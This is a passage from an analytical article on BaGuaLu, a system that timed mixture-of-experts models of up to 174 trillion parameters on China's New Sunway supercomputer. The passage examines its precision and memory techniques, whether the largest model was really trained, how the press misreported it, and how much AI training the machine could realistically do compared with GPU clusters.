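These savings require several nodes to hold the same expert. If only one node holds it, that node has to store the full state and do the whole update. ParO therefore helps least when a model is so large that its experts fill the machine, which is also when memory is scarcest.

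A rough calculation for a model with 174 trillion parameters illustrates this. At 16 bytes per parameter, one copy takes 2.8 petabytes (1 petabyte is a million gigabytes). The 96,000 nodes have 9.2 petabytes of memory in total, enough for three copies without ParO. With ParO, the optimiser state, which accounts for 12 of the 16 bytes, takes 2.1 petabytes however many copies there are. Each copy then needs only another 0.7 petabytes, so ten fit. In practice fewer would fit, because the nodes must also store each layer's intermediate results, and the ordinary layers take up space on every node.

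MoDa and ParO work well together because nodes that hold the same expert can exchange gradients and updated parameters over the fast part of the network if they are in the same supernode.

### Choosing a number format for each layer

New Sunway's processors are four times as fast in FP16 as in FP32, so training a large model entirely in FP32 would waste much of their speed. But the standard mixed-precision methods either ran slowly on this machine or failed to converge, meaning that the model's error didn't settle at a low value.

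The best-known recipes, labelled O0 to O3, come from Apex, an Nvidia software library. O0 uses FP32 throughout. O1 keeps the parameters in FP32 and uses a fixed list to choose the format for each operation, with matrix multiplications in FP16 and numerically sensitive steps, such as long sums, in FP32. O2 stores nearly the whole model in FP16 but keeps an FP32 copy of the parameters for the optimiser. O3 uses FP16 for everything.

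O1 is safe, but it constantly converts numbers between formats. Conversion involves almost no arithmetic and a lot of memory traffic, the worst combination for a Sunway chip. To convert a billion parameters from FP32 to FP16, a node must read 4 GB and write 2 GB, which takes 0.025 seconds at 240 GB/s. In the same time, the chip could in theory run the forward pass through those parameters for about 700 tokens. With only a few hundred tokens per expert, conversion could take longer than the useful work.

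The recipes that keep almost everything in FP16 avoid most conversions, but they give up the extra precision that some parts of a model need. MoE models seem especially sensitive to low precision. *Switch Transformers* tried putting experts into the attention layers, where a model compares tokens with one another. These models trained in FP32, with slightly better quality than the standard design, but diverged in BF16. Even the standard design, which trained well in BF16, switched to FP32 inside the router to calculate the experts' scores, then converted back before sending anything over the network.

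BaGuaLu instead sets the precision layer by layer. Layers that tolerate low precision run in FP16 throughout, while sensitive ones stay in FP32. Data changes format only when it passes between layers with different precision, so there are far fewer conversions than with O1. The drawback is that someone has to identify the sensitive layers, which may differ from model to model.

The team measured a speed-up of 92.0% over FP32 with this scheme, compared with 41.5% for O1. Rearranging where the conversions take place therefore made BaGuaLu's scheme about 36% faster than O1. It still ran slightly less than twice as fast as FP32, although the chip's 16-bit peak is four times its FP32 peak.

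Two explanations for the missing factor of two are plausible. The first is that only some of the work ran in FP16. If about 64% of the original FP32 time had become four times faster and the rest had stayed the same, the overall gain would have been 92%. The second is that memory or the network limited the speed. FP16 numbers are half the size of FP32 numbers, so a program that spends all its time moving data can become at most twice as fast, and a 92% gain is close to that limit. Most likely both effects contributed. Multiplying New Sunway's FP32 training speed by four would therefore greatly overestimate its speed in mixed precision.

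### Saving checkpoints

A machine with 96,000 nodes breaks down often, even if each node is reliable. If each node fails once every ten years on average, a node somewhere in the machine fails about every 55 minutes. A training run must therefore regularly save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and optimiser state that it can restart from.

For the largest models this means writing petabytes of optimiser state, and the nodes may not be able to train in the meantime.

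Data travels to the disks over the same uneven network as all other traffic, so it matters which nodes do the writing. According to Zheng's talk, as reported by 谢 and 张, reaching full storage bandwidth requires enough processes writing at once, spread evenly across the supernodes. If all the writers were in a few supernodes, those supernodes' links to the rest of the machine would become the bottleneck while the other supernodes' links sat idle. The layout of the experts also matters, because only one copy of each expert needs to go to disk, and the software has to pick the copies so that each supernode writes a similar share.

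### Sixty thousand lines of code

BaGuaLu also needed fast code for the calculations inside each node. Deep-learning programs consist of operators, routines that each do one kind of calculation, such as multiplying matrices or normalising a list of numbers. Nvidia supplies most of these ready-made for its GPUs, but the BaGuaLu team wrote about 60,000 lines of custom operator code for New Sunway.

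Much of the effort goes into details that a GPU programmer never has to think about, such as the core-to-core transfer that helped raise memory bandwidth to 240 GB/s. In the talk that 谢 and 张 reported, Zheng explained that if all 64 cores in a group request data separately, their requests clog the ring-shaped network that connects them to main memory. The eight cores on the diagonal of the grid therefore combine the requests for their rows. The programmers also made the core groups access memory in different orders, so that they don't all use the same part of it at once.

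More work remained after the 60,000 lines of code. New Sunway's processors can run with each core group working separately or in an "all-shared" mode, in which one program uses all six groups and their combined memory. The all-shared mode is more convenient for large models, but most of the work on AI operators had gone into the other mode. *SwFormer*, a later project, split the operators for the all-shared mode into smaller pieces and searched for the best piece size. This made training GPT-3-style models with 6.7 and 13 billion parameters up to 1.27 times as fast as with the existing operator libraries. Reordering the pieces gave a further speedup of up to 1.32 times.

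Gains this large, on models thousands of times smaller than BaGuaLu's largest, suggest that Sunway's software still had plenty of room for improvement. They also show that a laboratory moving to such a machine can't expect a training program copied from a GPU cluster to run well, and that it needs people who know both AI and the chip's peculiarities.

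## What does 174 trillion parameters mean, and was such a model trained?

The BaGuaLu team probably never trained a model with 174 trillion parameters in the usual sense. They set one up on 96,000 nodes and measured how fast it ran. The only learning curve in the BaGuaLu paper is for a model with 1.93 trillion parameters, which ran for 500 steps on half the machine. The figure of 174 trillion is correct, but it mostly reflects how much memory New Sunway has.

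### Where the number comes from

The paper lists the dimensions of each model, so anyone can rebuild the total. The largest model has three layers with 96,000 experts each. An expert consists of two matrices. The first expands a token from a list of 4,096 numbers to one of 73,728, and the second shrinks it back to 4,096. This gives:

3 layers × 96,000 experts × 2 matrices × 4,096 × 73,728 ≈ 173.9 trillion parameters

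The rest of the model, such as the attention layers, is too small to change the rounded total.

Each of the three layers has one expert per node in use, so each node holds three experts, with 1.8 billion parameters in total. At the 16 bytes per parameter that mixed-precision training usually needs, these take up 29 of the node's 96 GB, and the ordinary layers and intermediate results also need space. The same design would have had 87 trillion parameters on 48,000 nodes and 348 trillion on 192,000, with no change in the work for each token.

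This arrangement leaves only one copy of each expert, so the nodes have no expert gradients to add up and ParO can't save memory on the experts.

The model also has an unusual shape for a language model. Its experts are 18 times as wide inside as at their input and output, while four times is more usual, and it has only three layers, while GPT-3 has 96. With experts of the usual width, the same 174 trillion parameters would have filled 13 or 14 layers. The team probably chose a few very wide layers because they suit the machine. Three layers need only 12 all-to-all exchanges per training step, while 14 would need 56, and the chip multiplies large matrices more efficiently than small ones. These are good reasons in a speed test, but a useful language model needs depth, because each layer can only build on the output of the layers before it.

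### Two billion parameters at a time

The model dimensions in the paper also give the number of active parameters per token. If the router picks one expert per layer, a token in the 174-trillion-parameter model passes through three experts of 604 million parameters each, or 1.8 billion. The attention layers add 0.2 billion, for a total of about 2.0 billion. The same calculation gives about 6.7 billion for the team's 14.5-trillion-parameter model and 5.6 billion for the 1.93-trillion one, so the largest model uses the least computation per token.

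These figures leave out the router and the embeddings (the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers). A router is normally small enough to ignore, but a standard one has 4,096 parameters per expert, which would add 1.2 billion parameters across three layers of 96,000 experts each. Even if the team used such a router, the largest model would have 3.2 billion active parameters, still fewer than the other two.

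At 2.0 billion active parameters, training takes about 12 billion operations per token. GPT-2, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed about 9 billion, and GPT-3 needed about a trillion.

Developers of later mixture-of-experts models chose very different proportions. The table compares BaGuaLu's three models with some leading open-weight models of 2025 and 2026, whose parameters anyone can download. The companies behind the strongest closed models generally don't publish these figures.

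| Model | Year | Total parameters | Active per token | Total for each active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaGuaLu, largest | 2022 | 174 trillion | 2.0 billion | 86,000 |
| BaGuaLu, middle | 2022 | 14.5 trillion | 6.7 billion | 2,200 |
| BaGuaLu, smallest | 2022 | 1.93 trillion | 5.6 billion | 340 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 18 |
| Kimi K2 | 2025 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 31 |
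| GLM-5 | 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | 19 |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 2026 | 1 trillion | 22 billion | 45 |

Jie Tang, a Tsinghua professor and BaGuaLu co-author, co-founded Z.ai, the company that makes GLM-5. GLM-5 has less than 1/200 as many parameters as the largest BaGuaLu model, but it uses 20 times as many for each token.

One reason not to build a model with 96,000 experts per layer is that there isn't enough text to train them all. The BaGuaLu team's dataset held 17.5 billion text tokens. If the router spread them evenly, each expert in the largest model would process about 180,000 tokens in one pass through the data, but each has 604 million parameters. A modern dataset of 15 trillion tokens would give each expert 156 million, or about one token for every four parameters. A common rule of thumb for dense models is 20 tokens per parameter, nearly 80 times as many. The rule doesn't apply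 exactly to experts, because they share the rest of the model, but that is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

The parameter count is an equally poor guide to how much computation a model took. *M6-10T* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2021) describes a 10-trillion-parameter Alibaba model pretrained in about ten days on 512 V100 GPUs, an Nvidia chip from 2017. Junyang Lin and Hongxia Yang later worked on BaGuaLu as well. Even if every GPU had run at its theoretical peak the whole time, the training would have taken about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. GPT-3 had 57 times fewer parameters, but its training on 300 billion tokens took more than five times as much computation, about 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

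Lin and colleagues used a two-stage method to reduce the computing resources needed for training. In the first stage, all the layers share one set of parameters, so the model needs little memory and trains quickly. In the second, each layer gets its own copy of that set, and the copies diverge with further training. They tested the method on a smaller model with 36 layers. On 48 GPUs, the shared version processed 248 samples per second and the full version 48. Switching from the shared version to the full one immediately raised the parameter count from about 90 million to 1.4 billion. The method seems sensible, and Lin and colleagues reported better results with it. But as they point out, the enlarged model is equivalent to the small one until it trains further, so a model can gain a great many parameters without learning anything.

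### What the team ran

*BAGUALU* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2022) states in its conference abstract that the system "can train" models with 14.5 trillion parameters at over 1 EFLOPS, but only that it "has the capability to train" a 174-trillion-parameter model. The paper supports the latter claim with a speed measurement, which shows that the model fits into the machine and that the nodes can complete training steps, but it gives no evidence that the model learned anything.

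The team did publish a learning curve for the 1.93-trillion-parameter model. They trained it on half the machine, "due to budgetary concerns", for 500 steps, on a dataset of images and text. The loss, which measures prediction error, ended at 3.46. If this is the usual measure, the model's predictions were on average as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely tokens. An untrained model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size that Lin and colleagues used, would start at a loss of about 10.8. So the model had learned a good deal, though the first part of the drop is easy to achieve by learning which words are common and which tend to follow each other. You can't rank the 3.46 against other models' losses, because it depends on the data and on how the software splits text into tokens.

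Five hundred steps is a very short training run. When Lin and colleagues compared their training methods on a limited budget, they trained models of at most 1.4 billion parameters for 4,700 to 25,000 steps. In many large training runs, the first few hundred steps are only a warm-up, during which the software gradually increases the size of the changes it makes to the parameters.

Calculating the run's total FLOP requires knowing either how many tokens the machine processed in each step, or how long the run took and at what speed. Neither the *BaGuaLu* abstract nor Ma and Zhai's project page gives these figures. As a rough estimate, if each of the about 48,000 nodes in half the machine processed between 500 and 2,000 tokens per step, the run used 12 to 48 billion tokens, a range that includes a single pass through the text in the dataset. With 5.6 billion active parameters, this comes to between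 4 × 10^20 and 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Training GPT-3 took roughly 200 to 800 times as much.

The short run is still decent evidence that the system worked at 1.93 trillion parameters. BaGuaLu changes the training process in ways that could easily ruin it, such as running some layers entirely in FP16 and moving tokens away from the experts that the router chose for them. A bad error in any of this would probably have kept the loss from falling at all. The loss curve is much weaker evidence about a long run, since large models often become unstable only after thousands of steps. It also doesn't show how much SWIPE's reassignments would harm a finished model, because the run didn't produce one. The paper reports no scores on language or image tasks, and neither it nor the project page offers the model's parameters for download.

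BaGuaLu is a systems paper, presented at a conference on parallel programming, about how to make a difficult machine run a certain kind of program. The team did not promise a working model, so it would be unfair to fault them for not producing one. Researchers in this field often run a very large model just long enough to time it. Nvidia did the same in *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron*, a blog post about runs on up to 3,072 A100 GPUs. Its engineers stated that they had not trained their models to convergence and had run only "a few hundred iterations" to measure the time that each one took.

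The BaGuaLu team also had a good reason to stop early. A full run would have occupied most of a national supercomputer to produce a three-layer model with only as many active parameters as a small model. The team's budget limited them to training their smallest model for 500 steps on half the machine, and it would hardly have covered a full run.

### How "can train" became "trained"

Some of the confusion came from the researchers themselves. Four of the BaGuaLu co-authors and a colleague published their Chinese-language article on 8 April 2022, three days after the conference talk. In its Chinese abstract, Ma and colleagues wrote that they had trained a model with 174 trillion parameters on a Chinese exascale computer. In the English abstract, they wrote only that such a model "is proposed". Timing a training step requires running one, so "trained" may be literally true if a handful of steps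 counts. They may have meant that, or they may have simplified the claim for a wider audience of engineers. Either way, a journalist who read the Chinese text would have had good reason to report that the model existed and had been trained.

On 22 June 2022, after the announcement of Frontier's speed had made exascale computers newsworthy, the South China Morning Post reported that the Sunway machine had "successfully run an artificial intelligence model as sophisticated as a human brain". The newspaper called the model "bagualu", but BaGuaLu is the training software. It also listed driverless cars and facial recognition among the possible uses, though the team had tested neither.

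Other outlets repeated the story and added mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *China Builds Brain-Scale AI Model Using ExaFLOPS Supercomputer* was sceptical about the machine's claimed speed but accepted that the training had taken place. It credited the work to scientists at NRCPC, the centre that builds the Sunway machines, but the conference page lists authors from Tsinghua University, Zhejiang Lab, Alibaba's DAMO Academy and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. The Independent's *China achieves ‘brain-scale’ AI with latest supercomputer* seems to have confused New Sunway with TaihuLight. It gave TaihuLight's history and its fourth place in the world ranking, then reported that the researchers considered the machine equal to Frontier, which had scored about 12 times as high.

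The Decoder's *Artificial Intelligence* gave the best press account. It reported that the team had trained the 1.93-trillion-parameter model and had demonstrated that the software could handle the two larger ones. It said BaGuaLu might soon make models beyond 100 trillion parameters possible. It also noted that the smallest model was already slightly larger than Google's Switch Transformer (1.6 trillion parameters) and the Chinese model WuDao 2.0 (1.75 trillion). Laboratories were competing on parameter counts in 2021 and 2022, which helps explain why a team would want to publish the 174 trillion figure.

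Barnett (2020) asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, *Will a 100 trillion parameter deep learning model be trained before 2026?* The question resolved as "yes" on 28 March 2022, eight days before the BaGuaLu talk. The question page gives no reason, but BaGuaLu is the only obvious candidate. If BaGuaLu was the basis, it was generous to count a timing run as training.

A follow-up question, Metaculus' *Will a dense machine learning model with at least 100 trillion parameters* (2023), counted only dense models. This condition is much harder to meet, because giving each node different experts is not enough. Forecasters at one point gave it a 28% chance of being met before 2026, compared with 90% for the original question.

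A commenter on the play-money prediction market *An AI model with 100 trillion parameters exists* reached the opposite conclusion about the record, naming M6-10T as the largest publicly known model, which leaves out BaGuaLu. Another argued that anyone with enough storage should find it easy to make a bad model with 100 trillion parameters. A third asked whether it would count to merge 1,400 copies of an existing model into a mixture of experts and train the result briefly. These anonymous comments carry no authority, but they identify the problem well. If the parameters only have to exist and have been through some training, the total mainly measures storage.

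The research institute Epoch AI keeps a database of AI models in a more useful format. It has separate fields for parameters, training computation, dataset size and hardware, along with notes on the evidence and on how confident its staff are in the record. An entry for BaGuaLu's 174-trillion-parameter model could list the hardware and parameter count, but there would be no basis for a training computation figure. For the 1.93-trillion-parameter model, that figure could only be a rough estimate like the one above.

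### Is it brain-scale?

The team calls a model "brain-scale" if it has more than 100 trillion parameters. The term compares parameters to synapses, the connections through which nerve cells pass signals to each other. The human brain has an estimated 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion synapses, so 174 trillion is near the low end of that range. The researchers wrote only that the model "rivals the number of synapses in a human brain", which is a fair comparison of the two numbers. The newspaper added the claim that the model was as sophisticated as a brain.

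You can't tell how capable a model is from its number of parameters. Kimi K2 and GLM-5 can write working software, and each has at most about 1% as many parameters as the lowest estimate of the number of synapses in the human brain. The largest BaGuaLu model has far more parameters than either, but after a few timed training steps it would have produced gibberish.

A parameter is also much simpler than a synapse. It is a single number that stays the same once training ends, and the model multiplies it by another number. A synapse changes strength while the brain uses it, over periods from milliseconds to years, and its effect depends on when signals arrive.

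The comparison is weakest in how much of the system is active at once. Brains are sparse too, since most nerve cells are silent at any moment, but a typical cell in the cortex still fires about once a second. If the largest BaGuaLu model read a single text at three tokens per second, about the speed of a person, each token would go to one of the 96,000 experts in each layer. With an even spread, each expert would be used about once every nine hours.

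## How much training could New Sunway really do?

At the highest speed BaGuaLu reports, New Sunway could do about 10^23 FLOP of training per day. A run the size of GPT-3's would take three days, and one the size of GPT-4's would take more than six months of uninterrupted use of the whole machine. That speed is equivalent to about 3,000 H100s, which was a lot of AI computing in 2022 but is very little by 2026 standards.

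### Measured speeds

The team timed its three models on 96,000 nodes, in both mixed precision and FP32. Together these nodes have a peak of 5.31 EFLOPS in FP16 (96,000 × 55.30 TFLOPS) and 1.35 EFLOPS in FP32. Dividing the measured speeds by these peaks gives the utilisation:

| Parameters | Speed in mixed precision | Share of FP16 peak | Speed in FP32 | Share of FP32 peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.93 trillion | 1.180 EFLOPS | 22% | 0.647 EFLOPS | 48% |
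| 14.5 trillion | 1.002 EFLOPS | 19% | 0.525 EFLOPS | 39% |
| 174 trillion | 0.230 EFLOPS | 4% | 0.198 EFLOPS | 15% |

BaGuaLu's two best-known claims, a speed above 1 EFLOPS and a model with 174 trillion parameters, come from different runs. The largest model ran at less than 0.25 EFLOPS.

Even a perfect program would fall short of the FP16 peak, because the sensitive layers run in the slower FP32. GPU programs also run some steps in FP32, and their developers measure utilisation against the 16-bit peak, so 22% is the right number to compare with theirs.

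According to the paper's breakdown of each training step, the 14.5-trillion-parameter model lost time mainly to all-to-all exchanges. Its parameters and gradients alone fill more than 600 nodes, so each exchange must span at least three supernodes. Tokens probably also travel in more and smaller messages than in the 1.93-trillion-parameter model.

The optimiser was the bottleneck for the largest model. Because there is only one copy of each expert, ParO can't split the update among nodes. Each node has to move about 51 GB in either precision to update its own experts, which takes at least 0.2 seconds.

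The speeds in the table fit this explanation well. Mixed precision made the two smaller models more than 80% faster, but the largest only 16% faster. If the largest model's update took the same time in both formats and everything else sped up as much as in the smaller models, the update took about 80% of each mixed-precision step. The remaining 20% would then have run at about 22% utilisation, the same as the smallest model.

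This model could therefore exceed 4% utilisation, because the update takes the same time whether a node has processed a thousand tokens or ten thousand. With four times as many tokens per step, each step would take about 1.6 times as long, and the speed would rise to nearly 0.6 EFLOPS.

The machine processed about 19 million tokens per second with the largest model and 35 million with the smallest, assuming two billion active parameters for the largest and 5.6 billion for the smallest. The largest model was slower even though it needed only about a third as much arithmetic per token.

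When the team went from 6,000 nodes to 96,000, the speed rose 12.5-fold in one series of runs and 11.3-fold in another, or 78% and 71% of the ideal 16-fold increase. This is respectable for a network with so little bandwidth between supernodes. It also implies that 6,000 nodes would reach only about a quarter to a third of their peak, so most of the shortfall is already present at that size and better scaling alone wouldn't fix it.

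### Which operations count?

The BaGuaLu speeds appear to come from hardware counters, circuits in the processor that count every arithmetic operation it does, including some that contribute nothing to the training.

The most important example is recomputation. The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass, but storing them all takes a lot of memory, so many training programs discard them and calculate them again later. This adds a second forward pass, which raises the chip's work from six operations per parameter for each token to about eight. Counting all of them would overstate the useful work by a third.

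For this reason many researchers don't use counters. They calculate how many operations the model's training requires, divide by the time it took, and express the result as a share of peak speed, called model FLOPs utilisation (MFU). The two methods can rank programs differently. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a new training system for GPUs from a group that includes Jidong Zhai, who worked on the original BaGuaLu. The group also used an existing system to train a model with 423 billion parameters on 512 GPUs. That system reached an MFU of 30.0% when it recomputed only selected steps and 24.6% when it recomputed every layer. A counter would have shown about 33% for the slower configuration.

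If BaGuaLu recomputed all its activations, only about 0.89 of its 1.18 EFLOPS was useful work, and its utilisation was 17% rather than 22%. The correction may well be smaller, because a Sunway node has a lot of memory relative to its speed, which gave the team less reason to recompute.

Even useful operations don't all improve the model equally. BaGuaLu gives every node its own text, so 96,000 nodes with one passage of 2,048 tokens each would process 197 million tokens per step. The Aurora project described below used 6.3 million. Processing more text per step gives a more reliable estimate of how to change the parameters, but each extra passage helps less, and the model still gets only one update per step. At 197 million tokens per step, GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens would allow only about 1,500 updates. A modern dataset of 15 trillion tokens would allow about 76,000, so the problem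 is less serious for very long runs.

GPU clusters suffer less from this because they need fewer chips, and because several chips can work on the same text. On its largest cluster, BaGuaLu-2 arranges 12,288 GPUs into 768 groups of 16, and each group divides the model's layers and matrices among its GPUs. Someone could write similar software for New Sunway, but the nodes would have to exchange even more data. Training on shorter passages would also reduce the batch, but the model wouldn't learn to use long texts.

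### How long would a training run take?

At 1.18 EFLOPS, the machine does 1.02 × 10^23 FLOP in a day. The table assumes it runs at this speed continuously and all the counted operations are useful.

| Training run | FLOP | Time on New Sunway |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^23 | 3 days |
| 37 billion active parameters, 15 trillion tokens | 3.3 × 10^24 | 33 days |
| A run of 10^25 FLOP | 10^25 | 98 days |
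| GPT-4, according to a common outside estimate | 2 × 10^25 | 196 days |
| A run 25 times the size of that estimate | 5 × 10^26 | more than 13 years |

The model in the second row has as many active parameters as DeepSeek-R1, so on paper New Sunway could train something like a leading open-weight model of 2025 in about a month. That would be much more impressive than holding 174 trillion parameters for a few steps, but the BaGuaLu team never tested it. Their three models had at most 6.7 billion active parameters. A model with 37 billion would divide its time differently between arithmetic and communication, and might even run at a higher utilisation because it would do more arithmetic for every token the nodes exchange.

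The training run behind the team's only published learning curve took at most 1.6 × 10^21 FLOP, by the rough estimate given earlier. Half of New Sunway could do that much computation in less than an hour.

### How many GPUs is that?

The 96,000 nodes have the same peak 16-bit speed as about 5,400 H100s, at 989 TFLOPS each. Comparing sustained speeds is fairer. If H100s run at 40% utilisation, each delivers about 396 TFLOPS, so about 3,000 would match BaGuaLu's 1.18 EFLOPS. Fewer than 600 would match the speed reached with the 174-trillion-parameter model, but they couldn't hold the model, because its FP16 parameters alone would fill the memory of more than 4,300 H100s.

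Assuming 40% is a little generous for mixture-of-experts models. BaGuaLu-2 reached 35% on 12,288 GPUs and averaged 32.9% across the cluster sizes Zhai and colleagues tested. At 35%, New Sunway would be equivalent to about 3,400 H100s.

BaGuaLu-2 also allows a direct comparison with New Sunway, because its 12,288 GPUs have the same total 16-bit peak, 5.9 EFLOPS. Each GPU, from an unnamed vendor, has a peak of 480 TFLOPS, about half that of an H100. Together they sustained 2.01 EFLOPS on a model with about a trillion parameters, 35 billion of them active. That is 1.7 times the best BaGuaLu speed, and it excludes recomputation, as MFU does.

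Other general-purpose supercomputers are also small as AI machines. Japan's Fugaku has 158,976 nodes, but *Deep Learning-Enabled Supercritical Flame Simulation at Detailed Chemistry and Real-Fluid Accuracy* gives its peak FP16 performance as 2.1 EFLOPS, which is about the same as 2,100 H100s.

New Sunway is much smaller than the largest AI clusters of 2026. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put the largest one in operation, Colossus 2, at about 946 MW in September. Nvidia rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, and the rest of the server, the network and the cooling roughly double this. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 946 MW would run about 676,000 H100s, with more than 200 times the computing power of New Sunway. The real ratio is probably higher, since newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. A cluster of this size could do in about three weeks work that would take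 New Sunway over 13 years.

### How much electricity does it use?

There is no official power figure for New Sunway. Data Center Dynamics gives 35 MW during the HPL test, but this comes from a single anonymous source of The Next Platform. The Next Platform's original report, archived as *More analysis “Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?”*, puts the test "in the ideal 35 megawatt power sweet spot", which sounds more like a design target than a measurement. The Next Platform later wrote that it would love to know how much heat the machine produces, so its journalists apparently didn't consider the matter settled.

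The 35 MW figure also looks too low. At 1.05 EFLOPS, it would mean that New Sunway does 30 billion FP64 operations per second for each watt (30 GFLOPS per watt), while TaihuLight managed 6, according to Feldman. Each New Sunway node would draw about 326 watts, less than the 374 of a TaihuLight node, despite having 4.5 times the peak speed. The Next Platform reports that the newer chip is made with a 14-nanometre process and the older one with a 28-nanometre process. The newer process would save a lot of energy per operation, but a fivefold improvement is hard to believe. Fugaku, with more advanced 7-nanometre chips, drew about 30 MW for its 0.44 EFLOPS, or 15 GFLOPS per watt. If New Sunway were only as efficient as Fugaku, it would need about 70 MW. A draw between 35 and 70 MW seems most likely.

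Newer supercomputers are more energy-efficient. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the Top500 and it did it without GPUs* puts the Chinese LineShine at about 52 GFLOPS per watt and El Capitan at nearly 61.

New Sunway is much less competitive with GPUs in training than in scientific work. Even if it draws only 35 megawatts, it uses about 30 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation at BaGuaLu's best speed. An H100 that draws 1.4 kilowatts in total and runs at 40% utilisation uses about 3.5 picojoules. New Sunway therefore needs at least eight times as much electricity as H100s for the same training.

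But the cost of electricity wouldn't stop a government that wanted to use the machine for AI. A training run of 10^25 FLOP would use about 82 gigawatt-hours if the machine draws 35 MW. At 8 US cents per kilowatt-hour, that would cost about $6.6 million, or twice as much if the machine draws 70 MW.

### A finished model on an American supercomputer

Aurora, an exascale machine at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago, is a good comparison because it was also built mainly for science. It has 127,488 GPU tiles, each of which is half of an Intel GPU. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models* (Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues, 2026) describes using 3,072 of these tiles, or 2.4% of the machine, to train a mixture-of-experts model on 4 trillion tokens. The model has 6.9 billion parameters, 1.3 billion of them active.

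That training run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOP, a tenth of what GPT-3's training took but at least 20 times as much as the training shown in BaGuaLu's published learning curve. The run lasted about 635,000 steps, compared with BaGuaLu's 500. New Sunway could do the same amount of arithmetic in about seven hours.

The finished model averaged 67.0% on nine standard tests. OLMoE, a model of the same design that another team had trained on slightly more text from the same dataset, averaged 68.5%. The close match is good evidence that Aurora's training software works over a long run. The BaGuaLu paper includes no comparable check. Vooturi and colleagues also trained a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters, which needed the same computation per token and averaged only 60.3%. So the extra parameters in a mixture of experts help, at least when the model has about five times as many total parameters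 as active ones.

The Aurora team then tested larger models for shorter periods. For one with 220 billion parameters, they increased the number of tiles 32-fold, from 384 to 12,288, and kept about 90% of the efficiency. That is better than BaGuaLu's 71% to 78%, but the Aurora team had an easier problem. Each layer's experts were all on one node of 12 tiles, so tokens never had to cross the wider network to reach them. BaGuaLu had to send tokens between hundreds or thousands of nodes. The Aurora test also used less than a tenth of the machine, while BaGuaLu ran on about 90% of New Sunway.

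Vooturi and colleagues don't give Aurora's absolute speed, so we can't compare its utilisation with New Sunway's 22%.

### What could lower the figures, or raise them

The training times above assume that the machine never stops, but at the failure rate assumed earlier, it would stop about every 55 minutes. A restart took Zhai and colleagues 284 seconds on 512 GPUs, not counting the time for a person to notice the problem and respond. If New Sunway restarted as quickly and saved a checkpoint every ten minutes, it would lose an average of five minutes of work per failure. Restarts and lost work would together take up about 18% of its time, extending the 98-day run to almost 120 days. Saving the checkpoints would take more time, and restarting 96,000 nodes could easily take longer than restarting 512 GPUs.

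On Aurora, some faulty nodes kept running but produced invalid numbers, which would have spread to the whole model. The team's software checks every node for invalid numbers. When it finds any, it stops the run and replaces the faulty node with one of several spares. It also keeps two checkpoints in case a failure occurs while it is writing one. Training on New Sunway would need similar protection, but the BaGuaLu tests were too short to show how well its software handles failures over weeks of training.

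BaGuaLu's SWIPE probably prevents crashes caused by uneven loads, because it divides tokens equally. Zhai and colleagues found that about 2.9% of steps had unusually uneven loads, with peaks of up to 2.6 times, and the extra tokens can overflow a GPU's memory.

Sharing the machine could limit training more than failures would. New Sunway also serves researchers in climate science, chemistry and quantum physics. A laboratory with constant use of a quarter of the machine would need more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, even without failures. A government could reserve the whole machine for a project it considered important enough.

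Software could raise or lower these figures. The people who timed BaGuaLu knew the machine very well, and another group could easily get much less out of it. But 22% is low enough that better software could probably raise it. A quantum simulation reached 4.4 EFLOPS with 16-bit arithmetic, about three quarters of the whole machine's peak, according to the archived 2021 report. Training will never get that close, because it has to exchange far more data between nodes.

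Results from Aurora suggest how much New Sunway might gain from better software. Faster code for the experts and a better division of the optimiser's work made training on Aurora 1.35 to 1.71 times as fast. Vooturi and colleagues also found that sending every token to all 12 tiles was quicker than sending each one only where it was needed, because Intel's software handled the simpler exchange much better. Not all of these gains would carry over, because some came from replacing ordinary code that the BaGuaLu team had already replaced on New Sunway.

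If SwFormer's two largest speedups on Sunway chips (1.27 and 1.32 times) both applied in full, BaGuaLu would reach about 2 EFLOPS, or 37% utilisation, which is as high as BaGuaLu-2's on GPUs. The 10^25 FLOP run would then take about 58 days, and the 5 × 10^26 FLOP run would still take eight years.

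## What has been trained on Chinese-designed supercomputers since?

Since BaGuaLu, researchers have trained neural networks for chemistry, materials science and satellite imaging on Chinese-designed supercomputers, some of them at more than 1 EFLOPS. But no one is confirmed to have trained a language model to completion on New Sunway. The fastest documented training run took place on LineShine, a newer machine in Shenzhen. LineShine's peak 16-bit performance is nearly twice New Sunway's, but the run was only about 30% faster than BaGuaLu's in 2022.

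SwFormer ran GPT-3-style models on Sunway processors only to make the training code faster. Someone may have trained a full language model on New Sunway in secret, but a Chinese company that did would have good commercial and political reasons to announce it, so the lack of an announcement is mild evidence that nobody has. It is also unclear what training one there would cost. Zheng Weimin, the BaGuaLu co-author, has spoken publicly about training on the machine, but no statement from him about the cost can be confirmed.

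### Quantum chemistry on 37 million cores

In 2025 a team trained a neural network for quantum chemistry on about 37 million of New Sunway's cores. At 390 cores per node, this comes to about 95,000 nodes, almost as many as BaGuaLu used.

The method was probably close to the one in *NNQS-Transformer* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2023), which uses a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, to calculate how electrons behave in molecules.

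Electrons in a molecule occupy spin orbitals, each of which either holds one electron or is empty. A molecule with 50 spin orbitals therefore has up to 2^50, or about 10^15, possible configurations. Quantum mechanics assigns each configuration *x* a number *ψ*(*x*), whose squared size gives the probability of finding the electrons arranged that way. A table of all these numbers would be far too large to store for most molecules, so the network learns to calculate them. Training goes roughly like this:

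1. The network generates a batch of configurations, one orbital at a time, much as a language model writes text one token at a time.
2. For each configuration, the software calculates a "local energy" from the laws of quantum mechanics.
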